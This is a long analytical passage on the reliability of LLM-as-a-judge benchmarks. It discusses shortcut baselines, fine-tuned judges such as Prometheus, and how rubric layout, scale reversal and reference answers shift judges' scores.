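Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks, including rating the fluency of summaries and the toxicity of online comments. They asked the models for both forced choices and response sets, and repeated each question to see how the answers varied. The models differed greatly in how they handled indeterminacy. In the fluency task, when a model rejected an answer, the estimated chance that it would also have accepted the opposite rating ranged from about 10% to 53% across models.

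They then picked the best judge for each task in two ways, by the usual agreement with forced-choice labels and by comparing response sets. They tested each chosen judge on practical tasks, such as filtering content or estimating how common toxic comments are. In the worst case, the judge chosen in the usual way performed 31% worse than the one chosen with response sets. In the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight models by forced-choice agreement and Mistral Small ranked seventh, but Mistral Small's filtering decisions were the closest to people's according to the response sets. Claude's consistency with people's decisions was 30% lower than Mistral Small's.

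These losses depend on an assumption about people. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to model the human response sets. They varied the chance that a person who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", within the range they had estimated for the models. In the toxicity task, Mistral Small is the best judge when this chance is around 30%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet remains the best if it is zero. These two models had estimated rates of 44% and 32%, but three others had rates of 11% or less, and it isn't clear which models people resemble. The 31% loss therefore shows how badly the usual method can fail, but ordinary losses may be much smaller.

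Collecting the missing information need not take many ratings. Guerdan and colleagues assumed that they had both kinds of rating for only 100 items and used these to estimate the rest. The judges they chose this way were almost as good as those chosen with complete response sets. An alternative that takes less work is to write the task so that indeterminacy doesn't arise.

For the adapted Vicuna Bench and MT-Bench, each gold score is a single number from a model, so there is no spread of human ratings that could reveal the doubtful items. In the puzzle about the man and the pole, a 1 and a 3 are both defensible for a wrong answer with partly sound reasoning. A test could accept either score, or the rubric could state that an answer with the wrong direction earns at most 2, which would make GPT-4's 3 a clear mistake.

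## Whether a judge can score well without judging

Even if every gold score were correct, a judge could match the scores without weighing the answers against the rubrics, because other features of the items may predict them. For example, if a benchmark included notes to a neighbour and the bad notes were all shorter than the good ones, a judge that counted words would do well. Researchers look for such shortcuts by training a small classifier to predict the gold scores, often with part of each item withheld.

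### Partial-input baselines

The best-known examples come from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs, crowd workers saw the first sentence and wrote a second one to fit each label. The second sentence alone should not reveal the label, but a classifier that read only that sentence beat always choosing the most common label by 35 percentage points, apparently because the workers' wording differed from label to label.

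Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models that see both sentences take the same shortcut. They collected 600 examples that a simple model had labelled correctly and rewrote the context by hand so that a different label became correct. A model that relied on the shortcut would have kept the old label, but the language model they tested gave the new one about three quarters of the time. They conclude that a successful baseline shows only that a model could be ignoring the context. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and datasets, and reports that some models did rely on the shortcut.

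A partial-input baseline is therefore more a test of the benchmark than of any particular judge. Finding out how a judge reached its verdict takes a further experiment, such as changing the answer and checking whether the verdict changes.

### A small classifier that beat GPT-4

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, studied the limits of fine-tuned judges, which are models with extra training for judging. They examined the open judges Prometheus, Auto-J, JudgeLM and PandaLM, and trained new models on each judge's data. One of the new models was DeBERTa, a text classifier about a twentieth the size of a 7-billion-parameter chatbot. It outputs a score and can't write feedback. The table gives Pearson correlations with the intended scores on the two halves of Feedback Bench.

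| Judge | Rubrics seen in training | Unseen rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 13B | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Vicuna 7B, trained to output only a score | 0.846 | 0.831 |
| DeBERTa | 0.835 | 0.813 |
| Vicuna 7B, trained to generate text | 0.826 | 0.815 |
| GPT-4 | 0.742 | 0.743 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.636 | 0.563 |

The GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 figures match those in the 2023 Prometheus paper to three decimals, so Huang and colleagues probably copied them, although they label the GPT-4 version as the later one from November 2023. Either way, a classifier that few people would trust to assess an essay did better on this test than GPT-4, one of the strongest models of the time.

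DeBERTa was given the full item but could read only 512 tokens. An answer and its reference take up about 400 tokens, before counting the prompt and the rubric, so DeBERTa probably lost part of many items and became an unintended partial-input baseline. If the lost part included the rubric, the classifier scored the answer without the criterion. Kim and colleagues found that a Prometheus model trained without rubrics did almost as well on the half with familiar rubrics, so losing the rubric would be less of a handicap than it sounds.

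With 100,000 examples, a small classifier may have learned to compare an answer with its reference, which is a limited form of judging. Or it may have learned how GPT-4 writes when asked for an answer that deserves a score of 2.

The trained models' errors give some indication of which is more likely. On this test, the scores of DeBERTa and the two Vicuna models correlate with one another at 0.95 to 0.98. Each model's scores correlate with the intended scores at around 0.83, so if the models had nothing else in common, their scores would correlate with one another at only about 0.7 (0.83 × 0.83). They therefore mostly depart from the intended scores on the same answers. If these were answers where GPT-4 missed the score it was aiming for and the trained models detected the miss, GPT-4 should also have detected it when it scored the answers. But GPT-4's scores correlate with theirs at only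 about 0.63, roughly what we would expect if they shared only the intended scores. The training data seem to have taught all three models something that GPT-4 didn't use in judging. They may have learned to recognize traces left when GPT-4 writes an answer to fit a target score, or just to misread rubrics in the same way.

Kim and colleagues attribute GPT-4's lower result to the difference between scoring an answer and writing one to a given score. This is a good defence of GPT-4 but not of the benchmark, because a judge that scores each answer on its merits loses marks whenever the generator's answer doesn't match its intended score. Results above GPT-4's 0.74 may therefore largely reflect familiarity with how the answers were made.

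A direct check would be to train a classifier on the answers alone, with no prompt, rubric or reference, but Huang and colleagues didn't do this. Withholding the answers would reveal nothing in the version of Feedback Bench with 200 prompts. Each rubric comes with one answer for every intended score from 1 to 5, so a predictor given only the rubric would have a correlation of exactly zero.

### Fine-tuned judges on one another's tests

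If fine-tuned judges had learned to judge in general, they should also do well on tests made for other judges. In the first three tests in the next table, the judge picks the better of two answers, and the figures are the percentages of verdicts that match the gold verdicts. The last column gives Pearson correlations.

| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Feedback Bench, unseen rubrics |
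|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.384 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.386 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.591 |
| Prometheus 13B, shown both answers | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | |
| Prometheus 13B, scoring each separately | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | 0.869 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72.6 | 64.4 | 42.7 | 0.563 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.743 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turns a language model into a classifier for one task. The worst results in the table do come from judges on tasks they weren't trained for. Prometheus did much worse than guessing when comparing two answers, and partly recovered when scoring them one at a time. JudgeLM nearly matched GPT-4 on its own test but had only half GPT-4's correlation on Feedback Bench.

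The judges transferred better between tests of the same kind. Auto-J beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test, and JudgeLM scored within a point of PandaLM. Some of the drop on Feedback Bench may also come from missing reference answers. The scoring prompts that Huang and colleagues print for the other three judges have no place for one, whereas GPT-4 had one when Kim and colleagues tested it.

LLMBar is a harder test of whether judges rely on appearances. In each pair in its four adversarial sets, one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't but looks better, for example because it is longer or more fluent. GPT-4 chose correctly on 64% to 77% of these pairs, depending on the set, where guessing would give 50%. Prometheus 7B scored 17% to 33%, and the other fine-tuned judges 17% to 47%. Several of the judges can rate two answers as equal, which may have lowered some of these figures,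 but ties alone would not explain why Auto-J fell from 70% on LLMBar's ordinary pairs to between 21% and 47% on the adversarial ones. The fine-tuned judges apparently preferred the better-looking answer.

Huang and colleagues also checked whether the judges respond to a request to assess one aspect, such as factuality or toxicity. On three sets of items about factual errors, Prometheus 7B was right 48%, 45% and 51% of the time with a rubric about factuality, and 49%, 47% and 53% with its original prompt. They infer that the judge no longer understands such instructions. But guessing would give about 50% on a yes-or-no question, so the judge was failing with both prompts, and it may have given different verdicts with each despite the similar accuracy. Another judge, Auto-J, did respond to such a request, as its accuracy on a safety benchmark was 87% with a prompt about safety and 72% without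 one.

### New tasks, questions and response models

Later fine-tuned judges transferred better. In *M-Prometheus*, Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models as judges in the same format for more than 20 languages. They kept the Prometheus method, including answers written to an intended score, but used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the new data. They then compared the judges with the original Qwen2.5 models on benchmarks that other teams had built in other ways.

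| Test | Qwen2.5 7B | M-Prometheus 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | M-Prometheus 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (English pairs), accuracy | 0.782 | 0.768 | 0.824 | 0.797 |
| MM-Eval (pairs in up to 18 languages), accuracy | 0.661 | 0.697 | 0.682 | 0.773 |
| LitEval (translated book excerpts), Kendall correlation with people | 0.177 | 0.435 | 0.311 | 0.479 |

On RewardBench, the training slightly lowered accuracy. On LitEval, it greatly improved the match with human rankings, and since those rankings aren't intended scores, the judges can't have improved by recognising answers written to earn a particular score. Training on intended scores can therefore teach a judge some real skill at judging. How much it teaches depends on how close the new task is to the training data, which here included 80,000 translations. Pombal and colleagues also trained a 7B judge with the translation examples but without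 the new multilingual chat data, and it reached 0.422 on LitEval, compared with 0.337 for one trained on chat data in five languages other than English.

A judge may also get worse as questions and response models change. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. The questions had checkable answers and included 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems. Judges compared a right and a wrong answer from the same model, and got credit only if they chose correctly with the answers in both orders. Guessing would achieve this 25% of the time.

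One of their best judges, based on Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, was right on 76.6% of pairs when the maths questions had appeared in its training and only the answers were new. With new questions, this fell to 68.6%. Before training, the model scored about the same on both sets (41.0% and 40.8%), so the new questions weren't harder. Some of what the judge learned in training applied only to the questions it had seen.

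When the answers also came from stronger models, accuracy fell further, to 65.4%. Singh and colleagues take such drops as a sign that fine-tuned judges aren't future-proof. But the untrained model's accuracy fell by almost as much, from 40.8% to 38.0%, so the stronger models' mistakes are probably just harder to spot. The gain from retraining is better evidence that judges become outdated. A judge trained on answers from the stronger models reached 69.7% on the same pairs, 4.4 points more than the one trained on older answers.

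These losses are small compared with the gain from training, which raised accuracy on new questions by 28 points. But the answers in the Prometheus benchmarks all come from 2023 models, so a judge's score on them may overstate how well it would judge a current model's answers.

### Predicting verdicts from the rubric alone

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, applied a partial-input baseline to checklist rubrics. They used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by clinicians, and ResearchRubrics, which has criteria for answers to research questions. Four small open models answered the HealthBench prompts, and a judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, marked each criterion as met or not met. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion's text alone, without the conversation or the answer.

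Most verdicts were the same, so plain accuracy is misleading. For answers by Google's Gemma, someone who always guessed the commoner verdict would have been right 89.4% of the time. The classifier was right 82.6% of the time. Balanced accuracy gives both verdicts equal weight:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{met criteria predicted as met}}{\text{all met criteria}} + \frac{\text{unmet criteria predicted as unmet}}{\text{all unmet criteria}}\right)$$

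The classifier's balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model had written the answers. Always guessing the same verdict would give 0.5. The classifier also did better than chance on ResearchRubrics.

The HealthBench figures may be too high. Bagaria and colleagues report a recall of 0.70 to 0.80 for the same predictions. For two of the response models, the F1 score is lower than both precision and recall, which can happen only if the figures are averages over the two verdicts. Recall averaged this way equals balanced accuracy, so one of the two sets of figures must be wrong. Criteria from one conversation may also have ended up in both the training and the test data, in which case the classifier could have recognised a topic and inferred that the answer was poor. Both problems cast doubt on the size of the result more than on its existence, since a classifier trained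 on one part of HealthBench also did better than chance on another part.

Even a perfect judge can give predictable verdicts, though. Suppose that half of the criteria are easy, such as "suggests seeing a doctor", and 90% of answers meet them. The other half are hard, such as "gives the correct starting dose", and 10% of answers meet them. A predictor given only the criteria could guess "met" for the easy ones and "not met" for the hard ones, and its balanced accuracy against the perfect judge's verdicts would be 0.90.

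This explanation fits well with Bagaria and colleagues' finding that criteria the judge marked as not met were longer on average, since a longer criterion usually requires more. They acknowledge that differences in difficulty could produce the association. To separate the two explanations, someone could train the same classifier on verdicts from clinicians who had read the same answers. If the criteria predicted the clinicians' verdicts equally well, we would learn about the difficulty of the criteria but nothing about the judge.

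The finding is still a problem for anyone who uses such data to test judges. If gold verdicts are as predictable as this judge's, a judge could match many of them without reading the answers. A score of 85% would then be much weaker evidence that the judge can assess answers, and readers would need the rubric-only baseline to interpret it.

### Reversing the answer or the criterion

Bagaria and colleagues tried to rule out difficulty by keeping the criterion fixed and changing the answer. They chose one criterion for each of 500 HealthBench conversations and had another small model, Mistral-7B, write one answer that met it and one that violated it. The judge then marked both answers. The verdicts for the 493 usable pairs were as follows.

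| Verdict on the answer meant to meet the criterion | Verdict on the answer meant to violate it | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | Not met | 186 | 37.7% |
| Not met | Met | 88 | 17.8% |
| Met | Met | 107 | 21.7% |
| Not met | Not met | 112 | 22.7% |

The judge reversed its verdict as expected in only 37.7% of pairs. It was right on 59% of individual answers meant to meet the criterion and 60% of those meant to violate it, barely better than chance. If the two verdicts in each pair were independent, both would be right about 36% of the time at this accuracy.

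So the judge did badly, but not necessarily because it followed the rubric's wording. A judge that relied on the criterion alone would give the same verdict to both answers in a pair. This one gave different verdicts in more than half of the pairs, and about a third of those were the wrong way round. Some of these reversals may be random, because Bagaria and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0, which makes a model's output vary from run to run. They could have measured this variation by giving the judge the same answer twice.

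Some of the answers may not have violated the intended clinical criterion while still answering the question, since this takes some knowledge and Mistral-7B is a small model from 2023. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the pairs by hand, but they don't report how often a second person agreed. Srikanth and Rudinger took more care with much simpler sentences. One of them made the edits, and the other labelled the results without seeing the intended label. Even then, their agreement (kappa) was about 0.77.

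In the second experiment, the answers stayed the same while Mistral-7B rewrote 1,000 criteria to mean the opposite. The judge's verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for answers from Meta's Llama. Bagaria and colleagues conclude that the judge is insensitive to changes in the criterion.

This conclusion depends on what "opposite" means. Suppose a criterion is "advises taking the tablet with food" and its reversal is "advises taking the tablet on an empty stomach". If an answer never mentions food, a perfect judge would mark both as not met. Nearly all the unchanged verdicts followed this pattern. The judge marked both versions as not met in 82.4% of Gemma's cases and 64.7% of Llama's. It marked both as met, which would almost always be a mistake, in only 0.8% and 3.1%. We can't tell how many of the unchanged verdicts were wrong without knowing how many answers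 addressed the point.

The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was also weak. It dates from 2024 and is far smaller than the models now used for most serious judging. The newer models that Dixit and Hosseini tested marked criteria from HealthBench Professional consistently, so they would probably do better. However, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that when models check criteria for research reports and code, weaker ones are very sensitive to prompt wording and even advanced ones still make many errors. Repeating the reversal experiments with a current model and answers written by clinicians would show how much of Bagaria and colleagues' result was due to their judge.

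### A fuller way to report shortcuts

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) is a good model for reporting such checks. It studies a related kind of judge, which reads the log of an AI agent's failed run and names the step or agent that caused the failure. A high score should mean that the judge compared the faulty step with the rest of the log. The paper proposes four tests of whether the judge did this, and each could be adapted to rubric-based benchmarks.

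| Test | Question | Possible version for a rubric-based benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Input restriction | Can a predictor find the gold label from part of the input? | Train classifiers on the answer alone and on the rubric alone |
| Cue following | Does the judge's output change when someone moves or rewords the cue? | Rewrite answers in another style without changing their quality |
| Residual accuracy | How often is the judge right where the predictor is wrong? | Report the judge's accuracy on those items separately |
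| Aggregation | Does the ranking depend on the mix of items or the statistic? | Report natural answers and answers written to a score separately |

Results from one set of 311 logs show why a single test isn't enough. In each log, the agent failed because it had been told to make a mistake at a particular step. A simple classifier that read one step at a time found the faulty step in all 311 logs, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8%. An even simpler cue was that the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the faulty step in all but one log.

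Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the later steps, which removed this cue but left the mistake in place. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost at most 9 points, so they hadn't been relying on the cue much. Judges trained on the benchmark's labels had scored almost 100% before the change, which would have put them 41 points above GPT-4.1 on a leaderboard. After the change, they lost between 31 and 99 points. A judge that leads on Feedback Bench after training on the Feedback Collection could also be relying on a cue, but nobody can tell without a similar experiment.

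On a second benchmark, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that read only the current step each found 82 of 163 failures, but each found 46 that the other missed. The difference between a judge's accuracy and a classifier's is always the judge's gains minus its losses, so Xu and Gao recommend reporting both gains and losses.

The tie also depended on where the failures came from. The classifier was right on 65.7% of the failures planted by the benchmark's makers and 20.0% of the natural ones, which agents had made by themselves. GPT-4.1 was right on 48.1% of the planted failures and 54.5% of the natural ones. Part of this gap may be due to subject matter, since all the coding failures were planted. However, when Xu and Gao looked at 468 failures from one domain, the wording of a step helped a classifier find planted mistakes but not natural ones.

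An answer written to deserve a 2 is much like a planted mistake, because in both cases someone asked a model to do badly on purpose. Such requests may leave traces in the wording that ordinary bad answers lack. A benchmark that contained both deliberately bad and ordinary bad answers could test for this by training an answer-only classifier on each kind and comparing how well the two classifiers predict the gold scores.

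## What happens when the rubric's layout or the reference answer is changed

Whoever writes a judge's prompt decides whether the score descriptions run from 1 to 5 or from 5 to 1, whether the scores are numbers or letters, and whether the judge sees a reference answer. If these choices change the score given to the same answer, a benchmark result measures the judge and the prompt together, and a company that lays out its rubrics differently may get different results.

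### Reordering and relabelling the scores

Li and colleagues were using a judge on a financial advice chatbot when they noticed that adding one example of an answer worth a 4 to the prompt shifted the scores of other, unrelated answers. They then tested five judges (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral Small 24B) on BiGGen Bench, FLASK and the adapted MT-Bench and Vicuna Bench. Their baseline was the Prometheus prompt with the score descriptions in ascending order, the numbers 1 to 5 and no reference answer. They compared it with prompts that listed the descriptions from 5 to 1 or in random order, or replaced the numbers with the letters E to A or Roman numerals. On BiGGen Bench and FLASK, they also added reference answers labelled with a score from 1 to 5.

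They measured the changes with the flip rate and the mean absolute deviation:

$$\text{FR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[s'_i \neq s_i] \qquad \text{MAD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |s'_i - s_i|$$

Here $s_i$ is an answer's score under the baseline prompt and $s'_i$ is its score under the changed prompt. The flip rate is the share of answers whose score changed, and the mean absolute deviation is the average size of the change over all answers. If four answers go from 2, 3, 4 and 5 to 2, 3, 5 and 3, the flip rate is 50% and the mean absolute deviation is 0.75.

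The table shows GPT-4o's flip rates on the two benchmarks that have human scores, and the Pearson correlation between its scores and the human scores.

| Layout | BiGGen Bench: scores changed | BiGGen Bench: correlation | FLASK: scores changed | FLASK: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | 0.615 | | 0.592 |
| Descending order | 23.6% | 0.623 | 23.4% | 0.608 |
| Random order | 22.6% | 0.630 | 24.9% | 0.589 |
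| Letters | 18.2% | 0.606 | 18.2% | 0.598 |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 0.617 | 15.9% | 0.591 |

Reordering the descriptions changed 19% to 28% of GPT-4o's scores across all four benchmarks, and 32% to 46% of the scores from Qwen3-8B, the smallest judge. Most of the changes were small. Under the descending order, the GPT-4o scores that changed on BiGGen Bench moved by 1.2 points on average.

The judges' correlations with human scores hardly changed. The five judges, four layouts and two benchmarks with human scores give 40 comparisons with the baseline. The correlation rose in 19, fell in 20 and stayed the same in one, and it never changed by more than 0.033. The new scores were therefore about as good as the old ones. Many of the affected answers were probably borderline, such as the photosynthesis answer that could get a 2 or a 3, where a slight change in the prompt can raise or lower the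 score.

Some of Li and colleagues' language is too strong. They describe nearly half of Qwen3-8B's scores on BiGGen Bench as "corrupted" by the descending order, but the model's correlation with human scores rose from 0.542 to 0.559. Roman numerals changed 52% of Qwen3-32B's scores on MT-Bench, the highest flip rate in the study, but that model's correlation with the gold scores from GPT-4.1 rose from 0.705 to 0.724.

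Li and colleagues recommend unconventional layouts, such as the descending order. This order improved the correlation for all five judges on BiGGen Bench, but for only two on FLASK. The evidence against a random order is a little stronger, since that order lowered the correlation for all five judges on FLASK and for three on BiGGen Bench.

### Plain reruns and reversed scales

A flip rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many scores would have changed if the judge had seen the same prompt twice. Li and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its most probable output at each step. Outputs can still vary between runs at this setting, and they report no reruns of the same prompt.

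In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), a different team from the makers of Prometheus, measured this variation. They ran seven judges twice on the same prompts at temperature 0, then once more with the scale reversed, so that 1 was the best score and 5 the worst. They converted each reversed score *s* back to 6 − *s* and compared it with the original. The table shows the results for six of the judges on BiGGen Bench.

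| Judge | Scores changed on a plain rerun | Scores changed with the scale reversed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 5.8% | 30.0% | 24.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.0% | 15.3% | 12.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 13.5% | 18.8% | 5.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 16.8% | 21.2% | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.8% | 15.0% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 19.2% | 20.0% | 0.8 |

Judged by the middle column alone, GPT-5 mini is more sensitive to the reversal than Gemma 4. But nearly as many of its scores changed on a plain rerun, whereas Gemma 4 is highly repeatable and most of its changes came from the reversal. (The percentages for the three commercial models fit a sample of only 120 answers, so the difference of 0.8 points for GPT-5 mini would be a single answer.)

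Across seven judges and five benchmarks, the reversal changed more scores than a rerun in 34 of 35 cases. In 25 of them, the difference was over two points and its confidence interval excluded zero. The effect is therefore real, but its size varies widely between judges. The 24% flip rate that Li and colleagues found for GPT-4o could be mostly due to layout if GPT-4o's scores are as repeatable as GPT-4o mini's, or mostly due to ordinary variation between runs if they are more like GPT-5 mini's.

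Subtracting the rerun rate is only a rough correction, because scores from the reversed prompt can be noisier. On part of SummEval, GPT-4o mini gave the same score on a rerun 90.2% of the time with the normal scale and 86.6% with the reversed one. Correcting with the average of the two rerun rates lowers the estimated effect from 25.2 to 23.4 points.

Chanwoo Kim and colleagues conclude that judges don't rely purely on the meaning of the score descriptions. But nearly every reader expects a higher score to be better, so human graders would probably make mistakes with a reversed scale too. Their statistic also treats all changes alike. A judge that missed the reversal and gave an excellent answer a 5 would count the same as one that moved an answer from 4 to 3. Complete reversals were probably uncommon, since averaging the scores from both directions usually improved the match with human scores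 slightly, and frequent reversals would have made the match much worse.

The reversal also affected some criteria more than others. On SummEval, six of the seven judges changed their scores least for consistency, where the judge checks a summary against its source, and most for coherence or relevance. Chanwoo Kim and colleagues hypothesize that judges are steadier when they can check an answer against something outside it. Safety doesn't fit this hypothesis well, because its scores changed a lot although its criteria are fairly explicit.

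### Preferences for a place in the list

Reordering the descriptions might change scores because judges tend to pick the option in a particular position, as people sometimes do in multiple-choice tests. This bias is hard to see in ordinary data because a judge that often picks the fourth description may favour that position or may have seen many answers that deserve a 4.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, separated a judge's preference for a place in the list from its preference for a score, using a method they call balanced permutation. They started with the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and repeatedly moved the first score to the end until they had five orders, then did the same from 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. Each score appears exactly twice in each place across the ten orders, so a judge with no preference for a place would choose each place 20% of the time, however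 generous or harsh it was.

The six open judges in the study differed in which positions they preferred and how strongly, so no fixed order can suit all judges. On SummEval, Gemma 3 27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. In contrast, gpt-oss 20B chose the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while gpt-oss 120B chose each close to 20% of the time.

The preferences were weaker on the adapted MT-Bench and Vicuna Bench, where Gemma 3 27B chose the last option 26% and 25% of the time. This may be partly because those prompts included a reference answer and the SummEval prompts did not. In a separate experiment, adding worked examples for both ends of the scale reduced the bias by about a third. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect, and writing the descriptions as continuous prose made the bias 21% stronger.

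Xu and colleagues found another order effect when a judge scores several criteria in one prompt. They rotated the criteria on SummEval and on HANNA, a set of stories that people rated on six qualities, including empathy and surprise. A criterion's position in the list made a statistically significant difference in 58 of 60 tests. In the worst case, one criterion's average score differed by 0.8 points between its best and worst positions. Someone comparing scores for coherence and relevance would do better to request them in separate prompts, or at least to vary the order.

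### Why averaging over several orders helps

Xu and colleagues also tested whether averaging a judge's scores over different orders brings them closer to human scores. Each judge scored every answer ten times, using the ten balanced orders, ten random orders or the usual order every time. The balanced orders gave a detectably higher correlation with human scores than the usual order in 8 of 12 comparisons, by up to 0.083. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones. Averaging over three different orders gave 70% of the gain, and averaging over five gave 87%.

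Both methods average ten scores, so Xu and colleagues attribute the advantage of using ten different orders over the usual order to reduced bias. But at temperature 0, ten runs of the same prompt are nearly identical, so their average is almost always a whole number. Ten different orders produce some variation, and their average can distinguish a weak 4 from a strong one. In their own results, raising the temperature increased Qwen3.5 9B's correlation with human scores on HANNA from 0.22 to 0.31 without reducing its bias, because the repeated scores then varied, which made their average more informative. A fair comparison would run the usual order ten times at a higher temperature.

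Other results also suggest that much of the benefit comes from averaging itself. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025, not the similarly titled work by Huang and colleagues) compared one deterministic score with five sampled scores on BiGGen Bench. The average of the five correlated best with human scores for every judge, ahead of their median and the most common score. Chanwoo Kim and colleagues found that averaging a normal and a reversed score improved agreement with people in 13 of 14 cases. But when they compared this with averaging two normal or two reversed scores, mixing the directions did not clearly beat both alternatives in any of 20 settings.

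Even in those 13 cases, the gain may come partly from how the correlation is calculated. For Gemma 4 on SummEval, mixing directions raised the Kendall correlation by 0.015 over a single normal score. In a later analysis with a different sample and treatment of ties, mixing directions did slightly worse than averaging two normal scores, even though Gemma 4's two normal scores were almost always the same. Averaging produces half-points, which break many ties, so it can look better or worse depending on how the formula counts ties.

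Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to each prompt and found that the top answer differed between the balanced orders and the usual order for 15% to 41% of prompts. Ties may also explain part of this finding, because with whole-number scores two answers will often tie for the top score, and averaging over ten orders may then separate them. The larger gpt-oss model, which had almost no preference for any position, still had a different top answer on 21% to 38% of prompts. Whatever the cause, this instability should worry anyone who uses a judge to pick the best of several answers.

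### How much the design matters for recent judges

A broader comparison from October 2026 is more reassuring. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 for toxicity, using four number scales and three levels of detail in the prompt. Averaged over all sentences, a judge's ratings differed from the human ratings by only 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 7.

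The worst design choice was a toxicity scale from −3 to 3, which made judges rate sentences an average of 0.31 points more toxic than people did. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think the judges read 0 as "neutral" instead of as the middle of the scale. For one judge, changing only the scale shifted the average rating by 0.93 points. Longer prompts that explained the scores reduced the problem.

In a second task, the judges saw difficult exam questions with the verified answers and marked 600 answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro as correct or incorrect. Their average accuracy was 96.5%, and neither a more detailed prompt nor less reasoning changed this much. But more detailed prompts made the judges stricter. Accepting wrong answers accounted for 81% of their errors with the shortest prompt and 52% with the longest.

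At 96.5% accuracy, a judge makes about 21 errors on 600 answers. With the short prompt, it would accept about 17 wrong answers and reject 4 right ones, so the response model would score about 2 percentage points too high. With the long prompt, the two kinds of error would nearly cancel out. So two studies could report different results for the same response model even though their judges were equally accurate.

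The choice of judge model mattered more than the design. On the 47 items where the judges disagreed most, changing the model reversed 36.5% of verdicts, while changing the level of detail reversed 17.5%. Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend combining two or three models. They also found that reducing reasoning did no harm. Similarly, *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* found that written reasoning adds little when the judge has clear score descriptions and a reference answer.

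These tasks were easier than those in most rubric-based benchmarks, because rating a sentence for sentiment takes little analysis and comparing an answer with a verified one requires little interpretation. The accuracy figure is probably also too high, because 553 of the 600 gold labels came from agreement among the judges themselves. Still, it would be wrong to assume that a current model's verdicts change as easily as Qwen3-8B's.

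### Changing the answer while the prompt stays the same

A low flip rate is good only if the judge also responds to changes that matter. In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu tested this on HealthBench and on WildBench, a benchmark of general questions. They kept the rubric fixed and damaged the answers in increasing amounts by reversing the meaning of statements, deleting parts of the answer or adding irrelevant text. Scores fell steeply when statements were reversed. Irrelevant text had much less effect, and more than 35% of the sentences often had to be affected before the score fell by a quarter.

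The plain-language summary of *RubricRobustness* attributes this to the automatic graders, but the rubrics may be the cause. If a checklist only asks whether an answer mentions certain symptoms and treatments, a judge that follows it will give full marks to an answer that mentions them, even if it also contains paragraphs about football. To test which explanation is right, someone could add a criterion such as "contains no irrelevant material" and see whether the judge then marks the padded answers down.

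### What a reference answer contributes

Reference answers affect scores far more than the order of the descriptions. The 2023 Prometheus paper tested this by training new versions of the 7-billion-parameter judge, each with one part missing. The table gives their Pearson correlations with the gold scores.

| Version of Prometheus 7B | Feedback Bench, seen rubrics | Feedback Bench, unseen rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
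|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| No rubric | 0.837 | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| No written feedback in training | 0.668 | 0.673 | 0.413 |
| No reference answer | 0.642 | 0.626 | 0.349 |

On the seen rubrics, removing the reference answer lowered the correlation by 0.218, but removing the rubric lowered it by only 0.023. The Prometheus paper suggests that the rubric may matter more on unfamiliar material.

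GPT-4 used the reference to write the Feedback Bench answers, so a judge may also be able to guess the intended score from how far an answer falls short of the reference, without knowing the criterion. On Vicuna Bench, where other chatbots wrote the answers, removing the rubric hurt performance almost as much as removing the reference did. Feedback Bench results are therefore weak evidence that a judge uses the rubric.

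Huang and colleagues trained a similar score-only model that did far better than Prometheus without written feedback, so the individual figures may depend on the training method. A different method might also change how much the reference answer contributes.

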